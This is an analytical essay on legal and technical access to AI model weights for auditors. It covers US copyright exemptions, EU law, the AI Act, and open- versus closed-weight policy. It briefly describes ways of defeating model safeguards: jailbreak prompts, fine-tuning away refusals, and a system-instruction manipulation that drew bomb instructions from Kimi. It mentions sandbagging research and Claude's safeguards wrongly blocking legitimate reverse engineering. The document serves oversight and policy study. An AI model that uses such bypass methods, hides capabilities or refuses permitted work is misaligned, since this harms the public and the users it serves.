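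Section 1201 also restricts supplying other people with the means of circumvention. *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls this a serious problem for people who are legally allowed to bypass an access control but don't know how. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, warned that most people who qualify for an exemption can use it only with someone else's help. An auditor with a legal right to decrypt a model might therefore be unable to hire a specialist to do it.

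### The exemption for security research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Anyone seeking a new exemption must show that the ban is preventing lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to in the next three years. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

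One of these exemptions covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. Someone who has bought a phone can meet this condition, but someone testing a model on the developer's servers without permission can't.

The exemption is for research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher therefore seems to have a reasonable case for decrypting the model on their own phone to find out whether an attacker could hijack it. The case is weaker if they want to find out whether the model treats women and men differently. The Justice Department told the Copyright Office that the exemption already covers many kinds of research on the security and integrity of AI models, but might not cover research outside security.

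NTIA thought the security exemption's wording could cover at least some research on bias and harmful outputs, since correcting them might improve a system's "security or safety". It asked the Register to adopt this reading if she refused to recommend a separate exemption for AI research. She declined, so whether a biased answer is a security flaw remains unsettled. Her reasons included that nobody had formally asked to expand the security exemption and that the two kinds of research might need different evidence.

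A researcher who clearly qualifies can still be liable under other laws. The exemption is no defence to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or for breach of contract.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported him and asked for a broader exemption that would cover "trustworthiness" research on any AI system, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs.

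The opponents included trade groups for the film, music, news and video game industries, and the organisations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The disc licensors worried that the exemption would reach well beyond chatbots, because manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players. Opponents also complained that the supporters hadn't identified which digital locks they needed to break. The opponents wanted Congress and regulators, not the Copyright Office, to make the rules for such a new technology.

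NTIA backed the exemption but proposed dropping the condition that researchers must use a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's permission, because most of the research in the record took place on hosted services without permission. It added in a footnote that the condition may not be an obstacle when a model can run on local hardware.

The Register called the research valuable and thought it was probably lawful under copyright law, but recommended refusing the petition. The supporters had to prove that section 1201 was obstructing the research. She concluded that the research they described probably didn't violate section 1201, and that the companies' control of their own services would still hamper it even with an exemption.

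The table sets out her views on the techniques researchers had described, along with one that they hadn't proposed.

| What someone does on a hosted service | The Register's view |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, or uses an account in ways the terms forbid | Not circumvention, because the person logs in with valid credentials; most district courts have agreed |
| Spaces out requests to stay within a rate limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to circumventing it |
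| Sends requests from changing internet addresses | Apparently not circumvention, though the evidence was thin; at least one court rejected a similar claim |
| Writes jailbreak prompts | Probably not circumvention, because the service appears to process them like other prompts |
| Fine-tunes a model in a way that weakens its safeguards | A claim would face several difficulties, one being that harmless fine-tuning can weaken them too |
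| Breaks into the login system, for example through a backdoor | Could violate section 1201 and other laws |

Her reasoning about jailbreaks depends on what a safeguard does. Developers may filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or train the model to refuse. None of these requires a password or anything similar for access. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, and the filters also miss many they should stop. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was trying to evade them.

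NTIA agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. It argued that if opening a second account after a ban counted as circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become section 1201 cases, possibly criminal ones.

But NTIA disagreed about some jailbreaks. A chatbot's hidden system prompt may be a copyrighted work, and if a developer trains a model not to reveal it, NTIA would treat tricking the model into revealing it as circumvention. On that view, the legal risk of a jailbreak depends on what the researcher is trying to obtain, since getting a model to explain how to make a weapon doesn't necessarily give anyone access to a copyrighted work.

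The Register's conclusions are useful to researchers, but they don't bind courts as a statute would. She also said that calling a technique lawful under section 1201 was "not an approval of this conduct".

### Did section 1201 deter anyone?

NTIA and the Register read the same evidence and disagreed about whether fear of section 1201 was discouraging research. NTIA relied on statements from academics, including an open letter whose more than 350 signatories named both account suspension and "legal reprisal" as deterrents. The Register wanted at least one example of a project abandoned or avoided because of section 1201, and found none.

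Two cases in the record show why she wasn't persuaded. A team testing jailbreaks ran only a small experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie and left it out of the main study, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension. The team didn't say it would have got round the suspensions if the law had allowed it. The image service Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that it could reproduce copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. The Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

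The record also included many studies that researchers had completed on ChatGPT, Claude 2, Bard and other hosted systems.

Research that never happened is hard to document, and a cautious university lawyer may stop a project without leaving a public trace. The Register accepted that supporters didn't need to produce a threatening letter. Still, the open letter can't show how much of the fear came from section 1201 and how much from the risk of losing an account, which an exemption wouldn't have removed. The evidence that section 1201 had a separate effect on hosted testing was weak.

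She also worried that if the Copyright Office granted trustworthiness research an unnecessary exemption from section 1201, people might conclude that similar testing outside the exemption was illegal when it probably wasn't.

### Why a shipped model is a different case

The Register limited her analysis to hosted services. The supporters had proposed wording that would also cover lawfully acquired devices, but they gave no examples of the law hindering research on devices. They also cited work on open models such as Llama 2, whose weights researchers could download and test without risking the loss of an account.

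Her main reasons for refusing the petition wouldn't apply to an encrypted model on a phone. The researcher already has the file, so no company can stop the research by suspending an account. The obstacle is the encryption, and decrypting a work without permission is what most people would first think of as circumvention. If section 1201 deters the researcher, an exemption could actually help.

A future petition could come much closer to providing the evidence the Register asked for. Suppose a team wants to check whether a face recognition model in a phone app makes more mistakes on darker skin, and needs the model's gradients to find the images on which it fails. The team could explain that black-box testing had missed similar failures in other models, that the app encrypts its model, and that the university refused to approve decryption because of section 1201. The Register might still refuse,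 for example if the developer offered researchers a readable copy on reasonable terms.

The encrypted packages that companies run in their own data centres would be harder to bring under an exemption. A customer who altered the approved software image to get at the weights would be trying to defeat the developer's system for withholding the key, and probably breaking a contract. The customer might own the computer but have only a limited licence for the model, so it isn't clear that "lawfully acquired" would cover both.

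### The rulemaking for 2027

The Librarian adopted final rules based on the Register's recommendations, and they took effect on 28 October 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) has a slightly misleading title, because security research already had an exemption and the petition's supporters mainly wanted to cover research that might fall outside it.

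The next round is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the Copyright Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* explains that the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but it names only Class 8, which concerns repair. Since the deadline for petitions has passed, AI researchers can get a new exemption in this round only if one of the ten classes covers their work.

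The Office set three deadlines for comments on the classes:

- 7 December 2026 for supporters' legal arguments and evidence
- 22 February 2027 for opponents
- 22 March 2027 for replies from supporters and neutral parties

Supporters of any AI-related class will need to present specific evidence early, because in 2024 the Register found the record on AI models thin even after written comments, a hearing and further meetings.

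The security research exemption looks likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes it, and the Register intends to recommend readopting every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That one will go through the full process again. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Terms of service and runtime licences

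A contract can forbid testing that copyright law allows. In the Register's view, the obstacle for the AI researchers in 2024 was the companies' terms of service and their enforcement. She had no power to exempt anyone from a contract.

Companies can enforce their terms without going to court. Researchers told the U.S. Copyright Office that a company may suspend a researcher's account and then block their email address, IP address and credit card. It may also stop selling them usage or stop returning information such as token probabilities. Losing an account can end several projects at once if a team uses the same service for all its work.

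Breaking terms of service is less likely to be a crime than it once seemed, according to two cases that NTIA cited. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, warning that a broad reading would turn millions of otherwise law-abiding people into criminals. A year earlier, *Sandvig v. Barr* involved researchers who planned to give employment websites false information to test them for race and sex discrimination. A federal district court held that merely violating a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. An AI auditor who creates fictional job applicants to test a hiring model is doing something very similar. The company could still close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

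Licences for closed-source software commonly forbid reverse engineering, so an auditor of a shipped model may need permission from both the model's developer and the supplier of the software that runs it. The maker of a car's voice assistant, for example, might agree to an audit of its model while the supplier of the runtime software forbids reverse engineering of the runtime. If the developer provides the original model file, the auditor can run it in open software and may not need the runtime supplier's permission.

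### The proposal for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and more than 20 other researchers asked AI companies to address these problems by making two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to protect these researchers from losing their accounts.

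The second promise matters because a legal safe harbour doesn't prevent account suspensions, as the proposal states. If Midjourney had promised only not to sue Southen, it could still have banned him.

A technical safe harbour is harder to run because a researcher collecting dangerous answers can look just like a criminal doing the same. A company that never suspends anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to exploit. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent institutions such as universities vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Independent vetting gives the company some assurance about who is testing its model without letting it pick only friendly evaluators.

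A safe harbour of this kind would help most with hosted models. It would reduce the legal risk of decrypting a shipped model only if the promise came from the copyright owner and clearly covered decryption, and even then the researcher would need the key.

### The right to study software in the European Union

European law treats the study of software more generously, though its rules predate modern AI. Directive 2009/24/EC, on the legal protection of computer programs, contains three relevant rights for someone who may lawfully use a copy of a program:

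- **Observing and testing.** Article 5(3) lets the person observe, study or test how the program works in order to find the ideas behind it, while doing things they are already entitled to do, such as loading and running it.
- **Correcting errors.** Article 5(1) lets a lawful acquirer do what is necessary to use the program as intended, including correcting errors, unless the contract provides otherwise.
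- **Decompiling.** Article 6 lets the person convert the program back into a more readable form if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it.

Contracts can't take away the first or third right, so a licence that forbids all testing or all reverse engineering is partly void in the EU.

The right to observe and test helps an evaluator who wants to run a compiled engine on their own computer and study its outputs. It helps less with a hosted model, since a customer who queries it over the internet usually doesn't receive a copy of the program. It also doesn't entitle anyone to extract weights.

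Article 6 could allow an evaluator to decompile the engine if they need to understand an undocumented file layout to write a program that works with it. But the evaluator may not use the information for any other purpose, so relying on the article for a general safety audit would be risky.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the right to correct errors fairly broadly. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), a public body had decompiled part of a program to disable a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors affecting its operation without meeting the conditions in Article 6. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must follow the contract's terms on correcting errors. The contract can't rule out correction entirely. An evaluator might argue that a harmful answer is such an error. A developer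 could reply that the software is working as designed and the evaluator just dislikes the result.

All three rights apply to computer programs, and it isn't clear that weights count as programs. The directive doesn't define the term. People usually understand a program as a set of instructions, while a safetensors file is a list of numbers that other software reads. Copyright in a program also requires it to be its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to say of numbers that training software has adjusted. On the other hand, the weights largely determine what the computer does with an input. The distinction is even less clear for a compiled engine, which stores the weights and the machine instructions that use them in one file.

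If weights don't count as a program, an evaluator doesn't necessarily benefit. The developer might lose copyright protection for them, but the evaluator would lose the directive's guaranteed rights to study and decompile. The developer could then rely on contracts, trade secret law or possibly the EU's separate protection for databases.

The law is clearer about file formats. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the same court held that copyright in a program doesn't protect the format of the data files it uses. A company can therefore write software that reads a rival's format without infringing the copyright in the rival's program, provided it doesn't copy the program's code. The court left open whether a file format could have ordinary copyright protection as a creative work in itself. Still, the ruling suggests that copyright is a weak basis for keeping a weight format closed.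 The ruling doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the key to an encrypted file.

### What European regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is following the law, if the documents it has requested aren't enough. It can also evaluate one to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

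The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights or file formats. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include white-box access on the provider's own computers, and perhaps a readable copy of the weights. But a provider could argue that an API is enough to answer the AI Office's question. If the AI Office were testing for hidden dangerous abilities, it could justify deeper access by citing the sandbagging experiments in which fine-tuning revealed abilities that queries had missed. If it only wanted to count harmful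 answers, the provider would have the better argument.

The mention of source code doesn't settle the matter, because source code without the weights can't reproduce a single answer.

Independent researchers can't use Article 92 on their own initiative. An academic who suspects a problem can send evidence to the AI Office and hope that it opens an evaluation, or the Commission might appoint them as an expert.

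### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in describing what outside evaluators should receive. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

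Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The first exception could cover many minor updates.

Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version rarely refuses requests, evaluators don't have to fine-tune the model to measure some of what refusals would hide.

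Signatories to the code also promise not to take legal action against these evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the company's policy on disclosing flaws. This comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects only evaluators the company has accepted.

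Unlike Article 92, the code mentions the model's parameters (its weights). But a company can choose whether to provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the parameters for download, so an evaluator can't insist on the weights. A well-equipped API can satisfy this part of the code even though, unlike published weights, it doesn't let an evaluator keep a copy of the model and repeat the tests years later.

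## Do the risks of exposing weights justify keeping them unreadable?

A company that can satisfy European evaluators with an API will probably keep its weights private. Its best reason is that nobody can take weights back after publishing them. This is a strong argument against publishing a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for shipping a model to phones in an unreadable file or for refusing to let auditors examine weights that stay on the developer's computers.

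### The case for closed weights

A developer can repair a hosted model after release. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open-weight models, put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

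People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards by switching off any filters and fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. According to NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, stripping the safety training from one version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop them refusing requests. Casper's group thinks enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make the job more laborious.

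Hosted models have weak safeguards too. CBS News describes how the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce bomb-making instructions. Mindgard interfered with the model's system instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a secure test environment. The attack didn't require changing any weights, so a similar one might work on a closed model. But a company that hosts its model can see misuse and respond. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that they had used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Moonshot can't see how its model is used on other people's computers.

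A developer whose weights were stolen would lose these advantages. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. The highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, was not yet achievable. RAND advised developers to keep copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people reach them. An extra copy for auditors therefore increases the risk of theft, even if the auditors are honest.

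Developers also want to protect their investment. A rival with the weights could sell the same service without paying for the training. It could also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch and could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier.

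In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from US models over millions of interactions. Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so an unreadable weight format doesn't prevent it, though it is a reason to watch for suspicious queries.

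### A bill against model extraction

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would punish foreign companies for this kind of copying. The State Department would publish a list of offenders, and the president could freeze their US assets. The bill's sponsor, Representative Huizenga, has also proposed adding it to another measure through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

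The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The person must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid this use. Someone who only counts a model's harmful answers isn't building another model, so the definition wouldn't cover them.

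A researcher who trains a surrogate on a closed model's answers, to look for attacks that might transfer, faces more legal risk. The bill's sanctions could apply to any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, including a university researcher in Europe. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and timing of queries, their focus on particular capabilities and the coordinated use of several accounts, but a large safety evaluation can show similar patterns. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting good-faith safety research, and the exemption would do little to weaken the bill against commercial copying.

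### The case for readable weights

In July 2026, technology companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The Victory of Open Weights"). The signatories argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a wide community of researchers will find and fix more problems. They concede that developers lose control of weights they release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

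Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and many companies that host such models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. Amodei denies that he wants to protect his company from competition. OpenAI and Google signed, although they keep the weights of their leading models closed.

The most successful tools in AuditBench didn't use weights, so NTIA's 2024 claim that access to weights is necessary for "most useful testing" of foundation models now looks too strong. But AuditBench depended on an open-weight model, as did the experiments on rounding and the tests that detected altered copies of Llama. Casper's group adds that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Without open weights, researchers outside the big companies would have had trouble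 developing many of the methods that auditors now want to use on closed models.

Open weights also help people when closed models refuse their requests. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's attempts at reverse engineering because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports.

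A team with its own copy of the weights can repeat a test years later, and it doesn't need the developer's approval to publish. It also has no reason to worry, as METR did, that the developer will deny it future access over a critical report. These benefits are hard to reproduce with any form of supervised access.

However, publishing weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Most have probably never had a serious safety test.

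### How much does a closed format stop a thief?

The two sides partly agree. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. The signatories accept that the risks are real. Neither side defends unreadable formats themselves, and the evidence for such formats is poor.

On phones, researchers with modest tools have often recovered encrypted models. On a server, a thief who can copy the weights can probably also copy the software that loads them, so an undocumented layout adds little protection. Access controls protect the weights better, as does hardware that releases the decryption key only to approved software. A developer can use both with an ordinary safetensors file, so it could publish the full specification of its format without making the weights noticeably easier to steal.

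A closed format stops casual copying, which matters to a supplier that sells the same small model to hundreds of apps. But like encryption on phones, it hinders law-abiding auditors more than capable thieves.

### Can a few auditors replace open scrutiny?

A vetted auditor may have training records, unreleased checkpoints and engineers to question. Someone with only the published weights has none of these, but there may be many such people. An example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose each vetted auditor has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault, and each outside team has a 5% chance. If they all work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

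four auditors: 1 − 0.70<sup>4</sup> ≈ 76%

28 outside teams: 1 − 0.95<sup>28</sup> ≈ 76%

With 100 outside teams, the chance rises to 99%. A few auditors can therefore match a fair number of outsiders, provided their access is much better. OpenAI's first four agreements let most assessors run queries and see records, but limited what they could publish.

This calculation assumes that the auditors are independent, and that assumption is weak. If four auditors use the same tools and those tools can't detect a fault, all four will miss it. The developer also chooses the auditors and the questions. Outside teams often share tools too, but each is free to try an unusual method. A sensible policy would use auditors for work that needs confidential information. Where the weights have to stay closed, it would also rotate the auditors and let someone other than the developer choose some of them.

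### Does the answer change with capability?

In 2024, NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public sources did. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* weighed restricting open weights, monitoring their risks and actively promoting openness, and favoured monitoring. It noted that restrictions would slow safety research and might push developers abroad, while the risks would persist if other countries didn't restrict their own models.

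The finding about weapons is out of date. By March 2026, Casper's group could cite several closed-model developers that had reported approaching critical risk thresholds, and estimates that open models were 6 to 12 months behind. If this gap holds, keeping one model closed delays public access to its abilities by at most a year, unless the developers of open models also hold back.

The value of a year's delay depends on the danger. The signatories use the example of cybersecurity, where defenders with a comparable model can look for flaws and repair them. Amodei's example is a pandemic virus, where an attacker might move quickly but vaccines and other defences would take years. Both could be right about their own example. Neither offers measurements, and Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions.

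He also wants the tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But if Kommersant's report is right, a US decision of 4 August 2026 applied new testing rules only to closed frontier models and exempted open ones, including foreign ones. That seems backwards, since a developer that discovers a danger after release can still correct a closed model.

Regulators can't use size alone to decide which models to test. NTIA pointed out that people make child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images with models that have far fewer than 10 billion weights, and that biological design tools of any size deserve attention if they are capable enough.

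Removing dangerous material from the training data may make weights safer to publish. In one study that Casper's group cites, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for tendencies such as toxicity, and it didn't work for gpt-oss. An attacker has less to unlock in a model that never learned a dangerous skill, but could still train it on the missing material.

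### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want developers to open a model only as far as tests show is safe. Most models could still be free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want its medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox without getting the raw weights.

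NTIA had considered a similar idea, staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for harm at each stage. The developer can reverse any stage before full publication if something goes wrong.

Vetted downloads carry more risk than sandboxes. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy was on the open internet about a week later. If each institution had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five institutions and 64% with 50. Each additional team makes it more likely that someone will find a fault, but also that the weights will leak. For a model that would be dangerous in public, sandboxes with good tools are the better choice.

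### Reference copies, conversion records and equivalence tests

Tiered release controls who may have the weights, but it doesn't help an auditor who has a compiled or encrypted product and needs to know what is in it. Four other measures would help, and developers could combine them.

For each version of a product, the developer could keep a readable reference copy, unencrypted and uncompiled, for auditors to examine. It should contain the same rounded weights as the product. The developer should keep both this copy and the 16-bit original for several years after retiring the product, so that a second team can repeat the audit. This proposal is the author's inference from the problems with compiled engines, though others may have proposed something similar.

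Attestable Audits already produces a signed record when it quantises a model. Requiring developers to disclose such a record for every conversion step, including compilation and encryption, is the author's inference. The hashes in these records don't reveal the weights, but the settings may reveal some engineering know-how, so the developer could show those settings only to auditors.

Gao and colleagues proposed a test of whether two copies of a model match. The author infers that a safety test should also be required after each conversion. The developer should have to show that any increase in harmful answers is below a limit set in advance, not just report finding no significant difference.

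Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the limit is an increase of 1 percentage point. The developer accepts a 5% risk of approving a copy that is worse by the full point, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is no worse at all. With separate prompts for each version, the number of prompts per version is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,420

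A limit of half a point would take about 9,700 prompts. A company that ships a product to millions of people can afford either test. Someone outside the company should choose the prompts, because otherwise the developer could tune the converted copy to pass.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface, with which auditors could write a tool once and use it at several companies. The author infers that such an interface should at least return activations, gradients and token probabilities, accept fine-tuning jobs, and report the hash of the weights behind each result.

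| Measure | Main cost | Whom it serves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Vetting people, monitoring use and running sandboxes | Researchers with recognised credentials | A leak is permanent, and independent researchers may not qualify |
| Reference copy | Secure storage and a new copy for every update | Auditors and teams replicating their work | Who chooses the auditors, and whether the copy matches the product |
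| Conversion disclosure | Keeping signed records and revealing some methods | Auditors and business customers | Whether the converted model behaves like the original |
| Equivalence tests | Thousands of graded answers for each conversion | People who use the converted product | Harms that the test prompts don't cover |
| Common audit interface | Building it, and limiting how much activations reveal about the weights | Auditors who work with several developers | Tests that the interface doesn't support, and trust in the developer's machine |

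### A small model on phones

A manufacturer might quantise a writing assistant with 3 billion weights to 2 bits, compile and encrypt it, and distribute the file to millions of people. A determined thief would then have many chances to attack it. Someone who wants a small language model for fraud or spam can already download a similar one legally, so making this one readable would add little danger. The manufacturer's main loss would be commercial.

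The manufacturer could publish a readable copy under a licence that forbids competing products. If it won't, it should at least give auditors a reference copy, with conversion records linking it to the file on the phone, identified by its hash. An equivalence test between the two would show whether quantisation had weakened the model's refusals. Even together, these measures wouldn't cover the rest of the product, such as a server model that takes over some requests.

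The answer is different for a small model used for security, such as a face recognition model that approves payments on a phone. Readable weights could make such a model much easier to fool, as the tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest, so the manufacturer has a good reason to give the reference copy only to vetted auditors. Relying on secrecy alone would be unwise, though, because a thief may extract the model anyway. The auditors should therefore attack the model with full access to its weights, and the manufacturer should fix the weaknesses they find before it ships the phone.

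### A frontier model that stays on the developer's servers

For a frontier model, the file format is irrelevant to outsiders, and conversion records matter mainly for checking that the hosted model is the one auditors tested. If tests show that the model could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer is right not to publish the weights, because the harm could be large and nobody could reverse the release. If the developer hasn't run such tests or won't let anyone check them, it is asking the public to take its word that releasing the weights would be dangerous.

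The same danger makes deep auditing more important. The developer can offer a common interface that supports fine-tuning on its own computers, and use trusted hardware to hide the auditor's questions. The reference copy should also stay on those computers, since a copy held by an outside custodian would give thieves another target. Auditors would lose some independence because the developer could still switch off the machine, so a regulator or contract should guarantee access for a fixed period.

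The case for secrecy also weakens once openly published models can do the same dangerous things. Withholding an old model then protects the public less, while researchers may still need it to check earlier results. The developer could then move it to a sandbox for a wider group of researchers, and later perhaps publish it. Özcan and colleagues expect that some models may never be safe enough for any tier of open release. Outsiders could replicate work on those models only through supervised access, and only while someone paid to keep the models running.
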